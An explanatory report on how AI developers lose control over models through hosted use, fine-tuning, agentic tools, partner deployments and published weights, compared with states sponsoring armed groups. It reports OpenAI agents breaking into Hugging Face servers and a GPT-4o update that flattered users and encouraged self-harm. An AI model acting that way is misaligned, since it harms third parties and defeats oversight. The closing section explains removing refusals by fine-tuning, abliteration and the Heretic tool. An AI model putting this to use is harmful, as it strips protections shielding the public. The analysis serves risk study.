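# Misuse of AI model weights, fine-tuning access and agentic tools by those who receive them

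## What a developer hands over, and what it can still see and stop

AI developers give outsiders access to their models through chat services, programming interfaces, software that runs on the customer's own computer, installations inside a customer's network, or files that anyone may download. Some recipients use this access to harm others or the developer itself. The form of access largely determines how much of this misuse the developer can see and stop.

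Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Claude runs on a service that Anthropic oversees, so banning an account cuts off its access to the model. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, cannot cut off users of gpt-oss-120b in this way, because it published that model for download in August 2025 and cannot take back the copies. People were downloading the model from the hosting site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) described this problem.

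A *recipient* is anyone a developer gives access to a capability, whether by agreement or by public release. A *partner* is a recipient that has its own agreement with the developer, such as a vendor, outside evaluator, cloud host or government customer. A *third party* is anyone outside the arrangement, and may be either the misuser or the victim.

### Weights, safeguards, fine-tuning and agents

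A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly, using examples. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who obtains the finished weights avoids that expense. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run, alter and pass on. Most such models are not fully open source, because their developers withhold the training code and data.

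*Safeguards* are measures meant to stop harmful use. Some are trained into the model, which learns to refuse certain requests. Others operate around it, such as filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and account bans. Once someone else has the weights, the developer's monitoring and bans don't cover that copy, and the recipient can switch off any filter that came with the download. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but the weights are numbers that the recipient can change.

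One way to change a model's weights is *fine-tuning*, which trains a finished model further on chosen data. People fine-tune models for minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes, and the same procedure can undo refusals. Another way is *abliteration*, a direct edit of the weights that stops the model from refusing. *Tamper resistance* is the effort needed to restore a harmful ability or remove a safeguard once someone holds the weights. It is a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

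An *agentic tool* is software that lets a model act in steps, for example by running commands, browsing the web or calling other programs. A chatbot asked for a program returns text that a person must copy, run and correct, while an agentic tool writes the program to a file, runs it, reads any error message and tries again.

Two further terms are central to disputes about harm. *Uplift* is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available means, so the comparison should be with a web search or an older model rather than with no help. *Marginal risk* is, similarly, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

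### Hosted use

In hosted use, the weights stay under the developer's control. The customer sends a request through an app or an API (an interface for programs) and receives an answer. The developer can record and filter both, refuse service to whole countries and close accounts. It can also change the model for all users at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version.

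Even where a developer has the most control, that control is partial, because the developer sees requests and must guess at their purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised the people on them as real. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas powered by Claude conversed with at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges behind it. Similarly, a purchasing agent in Moscow made requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches that were each mundane but together amounted to a scheme for getting round European export controls.

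In scientific work, a user's purpose may be unclear even to someone who reads everything. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity it associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian work. Some were potentially dual-use, meaning the same results could serve medicine or weapons. The company concluded that no filter can reliably identify a user's intent in such fields, and it did not claim that the scientists it banned had meant harm.

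Users also try to hide. They split a project across many sessions, or they buy access from resellers who pool dozens of customers. Some use services with zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no record of what customers send. The operator of one such platform, which served virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, regained access within days of a ban in May 2026. In another case, criminals worked for about three weeks with an access key stolen from one of their victims, so closing the account behind the key would also have affected the victim.

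Finally, a developer cannot control what users have already produced with its model. A subscriber who was probably a consultant in Bamako used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the design work. But the finished platform ran on the agency's premises with a locally installed model, so the ban did not affect it. Even ordinary answers can remain useful after an account is closed, since a rival can use them for *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

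All these cases come from Anthropic's own account of misuse that it caught. They are good evidence of the ways a developer can fail to see misuse of a model it hosts, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Fine-tuning access

With *fine-tuning access*, the customer supplies training data, and the developer trains the altered model and hosts it. Bengio and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5 among the models available this way. The developer can inspect the training data as well as the later requests, so in that respect it sees more than in ordinary hosted use. It can reject a dataset, keep its filters running around the altered model, and delete that model.

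A developer that offers fine-tuning gives up sole control over the refusals trained into the model. Casper and colleagues note that several research teams have tampered with models through fine-tuning services without holding the weights. Customers can also weaken a model's safety training without meaning to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets had this effect. Corrections also take longer, because fixing the original model does not fix a customer's altered version, which the developer must retrain or retire separately.

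### Agentic tools on the user's machine

An agentic tool usually leaves the model on the developer's servers but saves its work on the user's computer. Freelancers in Russia used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write and test software for a swarm of attack drones, and the tool saved the code directly in their project files. Anthropic could block their next request but could not delete those files.

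The developer sees only parts of the work. A group in northern Yemen ran several instances of Claude at once, one writing guidance software for a rocket, one doing research and one reviewing the code. Anthropic says it had limited visibility into the wider programme. It learned of an apparently failed test firing when the group came back within hours to find out what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the group, the group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline and without Claude.

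A user can also replace the model and keep everything else. One user in China, who was building targeting software with Claude, was also running a self-hosted model on an internal network and had already connected the software to it, so a ban would only be an inconvenience.

### Deployment inside a partner's systems

Some customers will not send their data to a developer's servers, so the model has to run elsewhere. In late 2024, Anthropic made Claude available on a platform from the defence contractor Palantir that had security clearance up to "secret". According to Scientific American, this made Claude, by public accounts, the first large language model inside classified systems.

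In 2026, a court dispute raised the question of how much control a developer keeps after handing over a model. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that fire without human involvement, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon argued Anthropic might "pull the plug" over its views on AI safety. A government filing cited in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* also raised the risk that the company could manipulate the models themselves.

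Anthropic told the appeals court that once the Defense Department deploys Claude, the company no longer has access to it and there is no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, 2026). The company also said that it has no visibility into the deployed model and that the Pentagon can test models before deployment (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026).

Both sides had something to gain from their version of the facts, and the judges who heard the case on May 19 did not rule that day. If Anthropic's description is right, it can influence how a customer uses the model almost entirely before delivery, through the refusals it trains into the model and the terms it negotiates. After delivery, it could still decide whether to supply a newer version. It could forbid a use but would have no way to find out whether the customer complied.

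A developer sees the least of how its model is used on classified networks, but working through commercial partners can also limit what it sees. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virology platform, the platform's users continued to access Claude through partners whose services retained no data.

### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can download and run the model without sending the developer any requests, so the developer has no requests to record and no accounts to close. The licence may still forbid certain uses, as the licences for Meta's Llama models do, but the developer can enforce those terms only against breaches it has heard about.

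Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model at any time but cannot close a published one. Hugging Face or the code-hosting site GitHub can delete a model's page, which puts off many casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. These copies also limit repairs. If evaluators had found GPT-4o's fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to switch, but those who preferred the old file or never heard about the new one would have kept the old one, along with every product built on it.

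The largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. The developer still has no control over how those actors use the models. Users' independence from the developer is also much of the reason for publishing weights, since it lets organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines and lets outsiders test the developer's claims.

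A developer can release a hosted model while somewhat uncertain about its dangers, because it can monitor use and make corrections. With published weights, it has to rely on what it learns before release, since any danger it missed stays in circulation. Bengio and colleagues observe that judging each release by its marginal risk does not fully solve this problem, because a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

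| Form of access | What the developer can observe | What it can restrict | What it can update | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Requests and answers, unless it has agreed to keep no record | Content, regions and accounts | The model, for all users at once | The account or the model, but no answers already given |
| Fine-tuning access | Training data, requests and answers | As above, and the training data | The original model at once; altered versions by retraining | The account and the altered model |
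| Agentic tool on the user's machine | Whatever the tool sends to the hosted model | Requests and accounts | The hosted model at once | Access to the model, but no files or programs already made |
| Partner's systems | What the partner shares; on classified networks nothing, by Anthropic's account | Terms of the agreement and trained refusals, both set before delivery | The installed model, if the partner cooperates | Future versions |
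| Published weights | Download counts and public reports | Licence terms, and trained refusals until someone removes them | A new version that users may ignore | The developer's own download page, but no copies |

### Neighbouring problems

Theft of unreleased weights is a different problem, because the developer never chose to share them and prevention depends on the security of data centres, hardware and staff. A thief can still do much the same things as someone who downloads an open-weight model. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights.

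A model that acts beyond its instructions, without a human misusing it, is a different problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. No recipient had misused anything, and banning an account would not have prevented the break-in. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions the episode because Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to investigate it after the safeguards on closed models misclassified its work as an attack.

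## Armed groups that turned on their sponsors

States have supplied armed groups abroad with weapons, money and training for far longer than AI developers have supplied outsiders with models, and they have had a similar loss of control. Some groups ignored their sponsor's instructions or made peace without permission, and a few attacked the sponsor. Political scientists have counted such cases and tried to explain them, and their findings help to identify when a supplier can enforce its terms on a recipient, though only part of the comparison applies to AI.

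### The principal-agent problem

A *principal-agent problem* arises when one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) that has its own aims and knows more about its own conduct than the principal does. Company owners face this problem with the managers they hire. Salehyan (2010), in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, applied the idea to governments that fight a rival state by supporting rebels inside it. Such support is common. Of the 285 rebel groups active since 1945 in Salehyan's data, 134 clearly had a foreign backer in the first period of the conflict, and another 30 allegedly had one.

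A government that delegates a war to rebels spends less and loses fewer of its own soldiers. Rebels usually know the terrain and the people better than a foreign army would, and local people are more likely to accept them. The rebels can govern any territory they capture themselves. Other states tend to condemn support for rebels less strongly than an invasion, and a sponsor that acts covertly can deny its part.

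In return, the sponsor gives up some control over the war. It may choose a bad group because it cannot tell beforehand how competent or reliable each one is, a problem known as *adverse selection*. Once support begins, the group may act against the sponsor's wishes, which Salehyan calls *agency slack*. The group might keep the money and avoid fighting, abuse civilians, or use the sponsor's own weapons against it.

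In the 1960s, Cuba sent Che Guevara to help the Congolese rebel leader Laurent Kabila launch a rebellion, but Guevara advised against supporting him, partly because of Kabila's drinking. In the 1990s, Rwanda armed and financed Kabila's new movement, which overthrew Zaire's ruler, Mobutu Sese Seko. Once in power, Kabila expelled his Rwandan advisers and armed Rwanda's enemies.

A sponsor can try to avoid such outcomes by screening groups before it supports them, as Cuba did through Guevara. Once support begins, it can place advisers in rebel units or rely on civilians and aid organisations to report abuses. It can also punish a group by cutting off supplies or expelling it from bases on the sponsor's territory. These measures are harder to use than their equivalents in ordinary business, because no court will enforce a contract between a government and a rebel group.

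Punishment also works only while the group needs the sponsor's support. According to Salehyan, the sponsor must give rebels enough to hurt the enemy but not so much that they stop fearing abandonment. This balance is harder to strike when the group has a second sponsor. The Angolan group UNITA received support from the United States, South Africa and other African states, so it depended less on any one of them.

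### When obeying pays

A short inequality captures much of this reasoning. Let *p* be the chance that the sponsor detects a breach of its terms, *L* the loss it would then impose on the group, and *G* what the group gains from the breach. Obeying pays when

p × L ≥ G

The following example, which is not in Salehyan's article, simplifies his argument and uses invented figures. A group receives $10 million a year from its sponsor and could make $3 million by selling some of the weapons. The sponsor has a 40 per cent chance of finding out, and would then cut off a year's support. The group's expected loss is 0.4 × $10 million, or $4 million, so it does better to keep the weapons.

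Suppose another government offers to replace $6 million of any support the group loses. *L* falls to $4 million and the expected loss to $1.6 million, so the group gains by selling the weapons. The original sponsor would have to raise its chance of detecting a sale to 75 per cent to make the two choices equal, since 0.75 × $4 million is $3 million. If the sponsor has already delivered all the support it ever will and has no other way to punish the group, *L* is zero and better detection would not deter a sale.

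A penalty deters an armed group only if the group can avoid it by obeying. If a sponsor has already decided to end its support, threatening to do so gives the group no reason to obey. The gain from disobedience may also be political, since a group fighting for its own state could value independence more than anything a sponsor can take away.

The inequality treats a rebel group as a single decision-maker, but a leader may want to obey while commanders in the field refuse. In *Fragile Proxies*, Popovic (2014) proposed and tested an explanation of rebel disobedience that centers on this possibility.

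### How often rebels defected

Popovic's dataset covers 188 pairs of sponsor and rebel group between 1968 and 2012. Each pair had to last at least two consecutive years, in a conflict with at least 25 battle deaths. Popovic included only explicit or acknowledged sponsorships, not merely alleged ones, reasoning that one cannot expect loyalty in a relationship that may not exist.

He searched news archives, leaked diplomatic cables, books and reports for acts of *defection*, meaning disobedience, desertion or attacks on the sponsor while the sponsorship lasted. He found 100. In the 54 mild cases, the group refused to carry out operations, or rejected a ceasefire, peace talks or a peace agreement that the sponsor backed. The severe category, with 46 cases, covers attacks on the sponsor's forces or civilians, but also giving up the fight, joining the enemy government, or entering talks with it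 without the sponsor's approval.

At least one defection occurred in 81 of the 188 pairs, or 43 per cent. Dividing the total of 100 defections by 188 would overstate this share at 53 per cent, because some pairs had more than one. Fifty pairs had a mild defection and 41 a severe one, so ten had both. The 100 defections occurred over 1,225 pair-years, or roughly one for every twelve years of sponsorship.

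The count probably misses many disputes. Popovic usually looked for signs that the sponsor was unhappy with the group. If the sponsor stayed silent, he counted only open denunciations, armed attacks and desertions. Governments and rebels both have reasons to keep disputes secret, and Popovic warns that he found only a fraction of the cases.

### Which groups defected

Popovic argues that an armed group's structure matters because a sponsor's orders have to pass through it. In a *centralised* group, a strong leader or council gives orders and the ranks decide only operational details. In a *decentralised* group, field commanders modify the leader's orders. In a *factionalised* group, leaders compete and their commanders often ignore the centre. Where the leader has little authority, a sponsor can frighten or bribe him into agreement and still not get what it wants.

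Popovic's estimates support this argument. In a given year, an otherwise typical group had an estimated 5 per cent chance of defecting if it was centralised, 9 per cent if it was decentralised and 21 per cent if it was factionalised. If those chances stayed the same for five years, slightly less than the average sponsorship, about 23 per cent of centralised groups and 69 per cent of factionalised ones would defect at least once.

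He also estimated how each factor changed the risk of defection during a sponsorship. The table gives the results as hazard ratios, where 2 means double the risk and 0.5 means half.

| Factor | Any defection | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step towards central command | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Shared ethnicity with the sponsor | 2.41 | 2.24* | 3.34 |
| Support from non-state groups abroad | 1.21 (unclear) | 3.28 | 0.65 (unclear) |
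| More than one state sponsor | 0.64 (unclear) | 0.79 (unclear) | 0.57 (unclear) |
| Training from the sponsor | 0.63 | 0.69 (unclear) | 0.49* |

An asterisk marks weaker evidence, significant only at the 10 per cent level, and "unclear" marks an estimate that Popovic could not distinguish from no effect.

Popovic found that rebels who shared their sponsor's ethnicity were more likely to defect, which is surprising because Salehyan expected ethnic kin to share a sponsor's aims and to be easier to monitor. (Popovic's text gives the increases in risk as 224 and 334 per cent, but ratios of 2.24 and 3.34 mean increases of 124 and 234 per cent.) Popovic suggests that these rebels believe support will never stop because the public in the sponsor's country sympathises with them. In terms of the inequality, the government may threaten a large *L*, but the rebels do not expect it to follow through.

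Outside support from diasporas, militant movements and other non-state groups was associated with mild but not severe defection. Its association with defection as a whole was no longer statistically significant once Popovic accounted for the other factors together. Having several state sponsors made no clear difference, contrary to Salehyan's argument. Popovic wonders whether allied sponsors sometimes coordinate their monitoring, but he did not test this. He recorded only whether a group had more than one sponsor, so he could not distinguish sponsors that would replace lost support from those that would not.

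An obvious objection to the main finding is that it may count the same event twice. When a faction breaks away and attacks the sponsor, a researcher could count the split as both the cause and the effect. Factions carried out 17 of the 100 defections, including 14 of the 46 severe ones. Popovic still found the association between structure and defection when he excluded groups that had fragmented in the year they defected and, in a separate test, when he added a lag between the two. However, he coded both variables himself from open sources, and knowing that a group had rebelled against its sponsor could have affected how divided he judged it to be.

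*Fragile Proxies* (Popovic 2017), a later journal article with the same main title as the thesis, again reported that structure was a robust predictor of defection. The estimates here for ethnicity, outside support and multiple sponsors come from the thesis and deserve less confidence than the finding on structure.

### Why sponsors accept less control

Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl (2021) found in *Indirect Governance at War* that many sponsors take less control than they could, despite its value. They studied 391 pairs of sponsor and rebel group between 1975 and 2009, and divided support into two kinds. *Hands-on* support includes troops, training, or access to the sponsor's territory or military facilities, which let the sponsor watch the group and withdraw something the group still needs. *Hands-off* support consists only of things such as weapons, money and intelligence. A sponsor can promise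 more of these or stop future deliveries, but it cannot take back what it has handed over.

Hands-off support is easier for the sponsor to deny, and it makes the rebels look less like servants of a foreign power. Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl expected sponsors to choose it when something else would keep the rebels obedient, such as shared ethnicity or competition between groups for the sponsor's favour. They found that ethnic ties raised the probability of hands-off support by about 12.6 percentage points, and each additional rebel group in the conflict raised it by about 1.4 points. They also found weak evidence that a long rivalry with the target state made sponsors more likely to choose hands-on control.

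They also found that states with larger military budgets were more likely to choose hands-off support. This contradicts the common view that sponsors give up control only when they are too weak to exercise it. A powerful state may be better able to tolerate waste and disobedience, and may have less to fear if the rebels turn on it. The kind of support stayed the same throughout in 351 of the 391 pairs.

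Together with Popovic's results, this suggests that sponsors often relax control where defection is more likely. They are more willing to do without control when rebels are ethnic kin, but Popovic found that ethnic kin defected more. They also rely on competition between groups, but in his main analysis the odds of defection were more than twice as high in conflicts with several rebel groups.

Weak control could explain why ethnic kin defect, but Popovic accounted for training and sanctuary, two of the main forms of hands-on support, and the link with ethnicity remained. The two studies use different periods and definitions, so neither settles whether closer control would have kept these groups loyal. The finding on competition is the less secure of the two, because it disappeared when Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl repeated their analysis with another dataset.

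### Pakistan and two militant groups

Pakistan supported several groups fighting Indian rule in Kashmir, mainly through its military intelligence agency, the ISI. Popovic compared two of them, Jaish-e-Mohammad and Lashkar-e-Taiba, which were both based in Pakistan, recruited mostly Pakistanis, and had links with al-Qaeda. After the September 2001 attacks, Pakistan's ruler, General Pervez Musharraf, sided with the United States and came under pressure to restrain both groups.

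Jaish was the ISI's favourite for a time. About three-quarters of its members came from northern Punjab, where the Pakistani army also recruits heavily, and the ISI expected this to make the group obedient. But its leader, Masood Azhar, had little control over his commanders. In October 2001 Jaish attacked the legislative assembly in Indian-administered Kashmir, killing more than 30 people. In December gunmen attacked the Indian parliament, after which India and Pakistan massed troops on their border.

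The attack on parliament may not have been an act of disobedience. Musharraf reportedly knew nothing about it and was furious, but according to one journalist, an ISI general approved it. A group can obey one part of a government while defying another, which makes it hard to say who the sponsor is.

Pakistan banned Jaish in January 2002 and froze its assets. Azhar appeared ready to comply, but most of the group's supreme council turned against him, and members quarrelled over the remaining money. A faction under Abdul Jabbar began attacking foreigners, Christians and Shia Muslims inside Pakistan. When the ISI told Azhar to stop them, he said he was no longer responsible for them. In December 2003 militants tried twice to kill Musharraf, and one of the two suicide bombers in the second attempt belonged to Jaish.

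Lashkar had a much tighter organisation. Its leader, Hafiz Saeed, had put relatives and close associates in the main posts, and commanders reported to him through a fixed hierarchy. When the ISI asked Lashkar to keep a lower profile, the group sent parties of ten to fifteen fighters into Indian-controlled Kashmir instead of large formations. Pakistan let Lashkar keep its large training camps and spared the group when it banned Jaish again in November 2003. Popovic found no record of Lashkar attacking the Pakistani state, although one senior member left to join a network involved in the attempts on Musharraf's life.

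The contrast fits Popovic's theory, but Pakistan also treated the two groups differently. Lashkar could keep its camps by obeying, while Jaish's members had lost their money and much of their freedom to operate, so they had less to gain from obedience. Lashkar's discipline may have earned it better treatment, which may in turn have preserved that discipline. Popovic's account of Lashkar, a very secretive group, also relies partly on Indian security officials, and he advises caution about it.

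Lashkar's loyalty to its sponsor, the ISI, made it no safer for the people it attacked than a rebellious group would have been. Popovic describes it as carrying out ISI orders to attack Indian police, soldiers and Hindu civilians.

### India and the Tamil Tigers

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, fought for a separate Tamil state in Sri Lanka. India has a large Tamil population, and its government wanted to stop violence against Tamils in Sri Lanka. Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl use India's early support for the Tigers, in money and material, as an example of a sponsor that relies on shared ethnicity to control the group it supports.

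India also supported rival Tamil groups, which should have let it play them against one another. But in 1986 the Tigers killed the leader and many members of one of these groups, TELO. Afterwards India had fewer alternatives to the Tigers, who had less reason to worry about being replaced.

India and Sri Lanka signed an accord in July 1987 that offered Tamils more self-government within a united Sri Lanka. India sent troops to enforce it and collect the rebels' weapons. The Tamil Tigers handed over some of their arms but refused to drop their demand for independence, and by October they were fighting the Indian army. More than 1,000 Indian soldiers had died by the time the last troops left in March 1990. In May 1991 a Tiger suicide bomber killed Rajiv Gandhi, who had signed the accord as India's prime minister.

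The Tigers were among the most centralised rebel groups, under a single leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, so their break with India fits Popovic's theory poorly. Central command makes fighters likely to do what their leader decides, which helps a sponsor only while the leader's interests match the sponsor's. India's plan would have denied Prabhakaran the state he was fighting for. *G* in the inequality had therefore become very large, and India could not impose an equivalent loss even with an army.

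### Russia and Wagner

Wagner was a Russian private military company, not a rebel group, so it would fall outside Popovic's data even if they extended beyond 2012. It fought for the Russian government in Ukraine and worked for Russian interests in Syria and several African countries. Salehyan says his framework also covers mercenaries and private military contractors, since they take on tasks for a state and may have aims of their own.

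In June 2023 Russia's defence ministry ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Wagner's head, Yevgeny Prigozhin, refused. On 23 and 24 June his men seized a military headquarters in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don, and an armed column drove towards Moscow. They shot down several Russian aircraft and killed crew members. Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the country's military leaders, not overthrow President Vladimir Putin. He called off the advance on 24 June under a deal brokered by the president of Belarus, and died in a plane crash two months later.

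Russia had ample means to monitor or punish Wagner. Putin said after the mutiny that the state had paid the group more than 86 billion roubles in a year, and its camps and many of its fighters were within reach of the Russian army. But the new contracts would have ended Prigozhin's independence, so he stood to lose his position even if he obeyed. A sponsor that tightens control over an established agent can provoke the defection it wants to prevent.

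### The Stinger missiles

In 1986, the United States began supplying Stingers, which are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, to Afghan rebels fighting Soviet troops. The Central Intelligence Agency sent more than 2,000 of the missiles through Pakistan. The last Soviet troops left in February 1989, but many of the missiles remained in Afghanistan, and American officials feared that someone would use them against airliners.

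The CIA then tried to buy the missiles back. Congress provided tens of millions of dollars, and the agency offered far more than each missile had originally cost. It recovered some, but several hundred were still missing in the mid-1990s. Afghan commanders also learned from the high prices how much the missiles were worth.

A commander who kept a Stinger after using it to fight the Soviet army, as its supplier intended, had not necessarily betrayed anyone. The danger arose because the weapon outlasted the purpose he and the supplier had shared. Later programmes of end-use monitoring, in which a supplier checks on weapons after delivery, address this danger more directly than efforts to judge a recipient's loyalty.

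Popovic's figures exclude such cases because he counted only acts against a sponsor during the sponsorship. They leave out Kabila's break with Rwanda because Kabila was by then head of a government. The same rule would exclude the killing of Rajiv Gandhi, which came years after India had gone to war with the Tigers. The 43 per cent figure therefore measures how often agents defected while a sponsor was still supporting them, not how often sponsors or anyone else came to harm from what the sponsors had supplied.

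### How far the comparison with AI holds

The principal-agent problem fits AI best where the developer and recipient have a continuing relationship. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse and close an account, so *p* and *L* are both above zero. *L* is small if the customer can easily get access elsewhere, as when the platform for virologists returned to Claude within days of Anthropic's ban. Developers can also cut off a recipient more easily than states can, since a developer that bans an ordinary customer usually loses only the fees, while a government that abandons its rebels may have to give up its war aims. But a customer as powerful as the Pentagon can impose losses on the developer in return.

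Popovic's work on the structure of rebel groups may also apply to partners that pass AI access on to others. A developer may have a firm agreement with a reseller but no dealings with the reseller's customers. Pressure on the reseller will then help only if the reseller can control those customers. This is an analogy, however, and a dataset of rebel groups cannot be used to estimate the rate of misuse by AI partners. All 188 of Popovic's pairs involved organisations that were already at war and that sponsors had chosen for their willingness to fight, whereas most people who use AI models want help with ordinary work.

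Published weights resemble hands-off support, but they are even harder to recover than the Stingers. Every missile that the CIA bought back or that someone fired left one fewer in Afghanistan. Someone who sells model weights can keep a copy and make more to sell, so a buyback would give people a reason to produce more copies.

Most people who download a model also have no relationship with the developer to betray, since they have taken no orders from it and expect no further support. Someone who uses an open-weight model for fraud may be breaking its licence, but that is far from what Popovic means by defection, and the victim is usually a third party. Loyalty is a sensible concern with a small group of partners, but for a public release the relevant question is what recipients can do to other people.

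A popular open-weight model also has far more recipients than any of the state sponsors Salehyan studied. He counted 66 countries that had supported at least one rebel group, and a country needed to have supported only six groups to appear among his leading sponsors. Even if each recipient of a model is very unlikely to cause harm, the chance that at least one will can be high.

Let *q* be the chance that any one recipient seriously misuses a model, and *n* the number of recipients. The chance that one recipient does not misuse it is 1 − *q*. If recipients act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one case is

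1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose, only for illustration, that each recipient has a one in 1,000 chance of serious misuse (*q* = 0.001). With twelve recipients, the chance of at least one serious misuse is about 1.2 per cent. With 5,000 it is about 99.3 per cent, and the expected number of misusers is five. To reduce the risk from 5,000 recipients to 1.2 per cent, the developer would need *q* to be about one in 400,000. Careful vetting might achieve that for a few partners, but the developer can't vet recipients of a file that anyone may download.

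Recipients may not act independently, because they may read the same instructions for removing a model's safeguards or respond to the same war or political crisis. In the extreme case, where either all 5,000 misuse the model or none does, the chance of any misuse is only 0.1 per cent, but the developer would face 5,000 misusers at once if it happened. Real recipients fall somewhere between this case and full independence. For the same average *q*, links between recipients make it less likely that any misuse occurs, but more likely that it is widespread if it does.

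## How safeguards are removed from downloaded weights

Once one person removes an open-weight model's safeguards and uploads the altered copy, anyone else can download it. How well refusals protect a public release therefore depends on how much work removal takes for the people who are best at it. Since 2023, that work has shrunk from a research project to a few typed commands.

### Why trained refusals are fragile

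A language model acquires most of its knowledge during a long first stage of training on text. Developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests in a later, much shorter stage. This later training changes which questions the model will answer but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a model that refuses questions about nerve agents may still contain much of the relevant chemistry.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured models' knowledge separately from their compliance with openly dangerous requests. They tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions themselves are harmless, so models rarely refuse them, but the answers indicate a model's knowledge of fields relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. Removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3 models barely changed their biology knowledge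 scores. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous requests about biology, and the altered ones with up to 95 per cent.

Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of a model. Each layer of a model turns text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews experiments by Arditi and colleagues on 13 chat models, in which refusal depended largely on movement in a single direction within that space. Suppressing the movement stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse. Young also cites work in which about 3 per cent of the weights were critical to safety and were separate from those that make a model useful. Researchers disagree about whether one direction is enough to describe refusal in every model.

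### Filters, fine-tuning and abliteration

Removing the external filters requires no extra computing power and no skill beyond running the model. It does not reduce output quality, but it leaves the model's trained refusals in place.

To remove refusals by fine-tuning, the recipient needs examples of compliance, some familiarity with training software, and usually more memory than the model needs to run. A common method called LoRA requires far fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues needed only about fifty examples to remove most refusals.

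Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of the models' answers. Dombrowski and colleagues asked the Llama models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another AI model grade the answers. Fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. Their multiple-choice results had not shown this decline.

Abliteration suppresses a model's refusals without further training. Software compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers, then edits some of the weights so that the pattern behind refusals no longer produces them. One graphics processor is enough for a model of moderate size. In the trivia test, abliterated models answered about as well as the originals.

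That result does not hold for every tool and model. Abliteration software is usually designed to limit how far an edit shifts the model's answers to harmless prompts, but Young found that a small measured shift did not guarantee that the model had kept its abilities. An edit can also make a model much more willing to comply with unsafe requests but only slightly more capable. In one experiment that Young cites, editing a model's refusals raised its rate of unsafe compliance from 10 to 47 per cent, while its score on security tasks rose from 0.46 to 0.50.

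### From Llama 2 to Heretic

The early demonstrations used Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of its 70-billion-weight chat version for less than $200 of computing. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes another experiment, in which training on 100 chosen examples for about an hour on a consumer graphics card made Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had previously rejected. These results showed that removing safeguards was cheap, but the experimenters were researchers who knew how to train models.

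Abliteration followed in 2024, and at first it also required a working knowledge of models' internals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann changed this in late 2025 by releasing Heretic, a free program that automates the whole process. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of altered models and the software built on them, found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's new altered models.

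In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, a company that evaluates AI models for safety, tested Heretic. The Irish Times' version of the article, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reports that the Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered a question about the lethal dose of the poison ricin that the original had refused to answer. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about dispersing a toxic gas indoors, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

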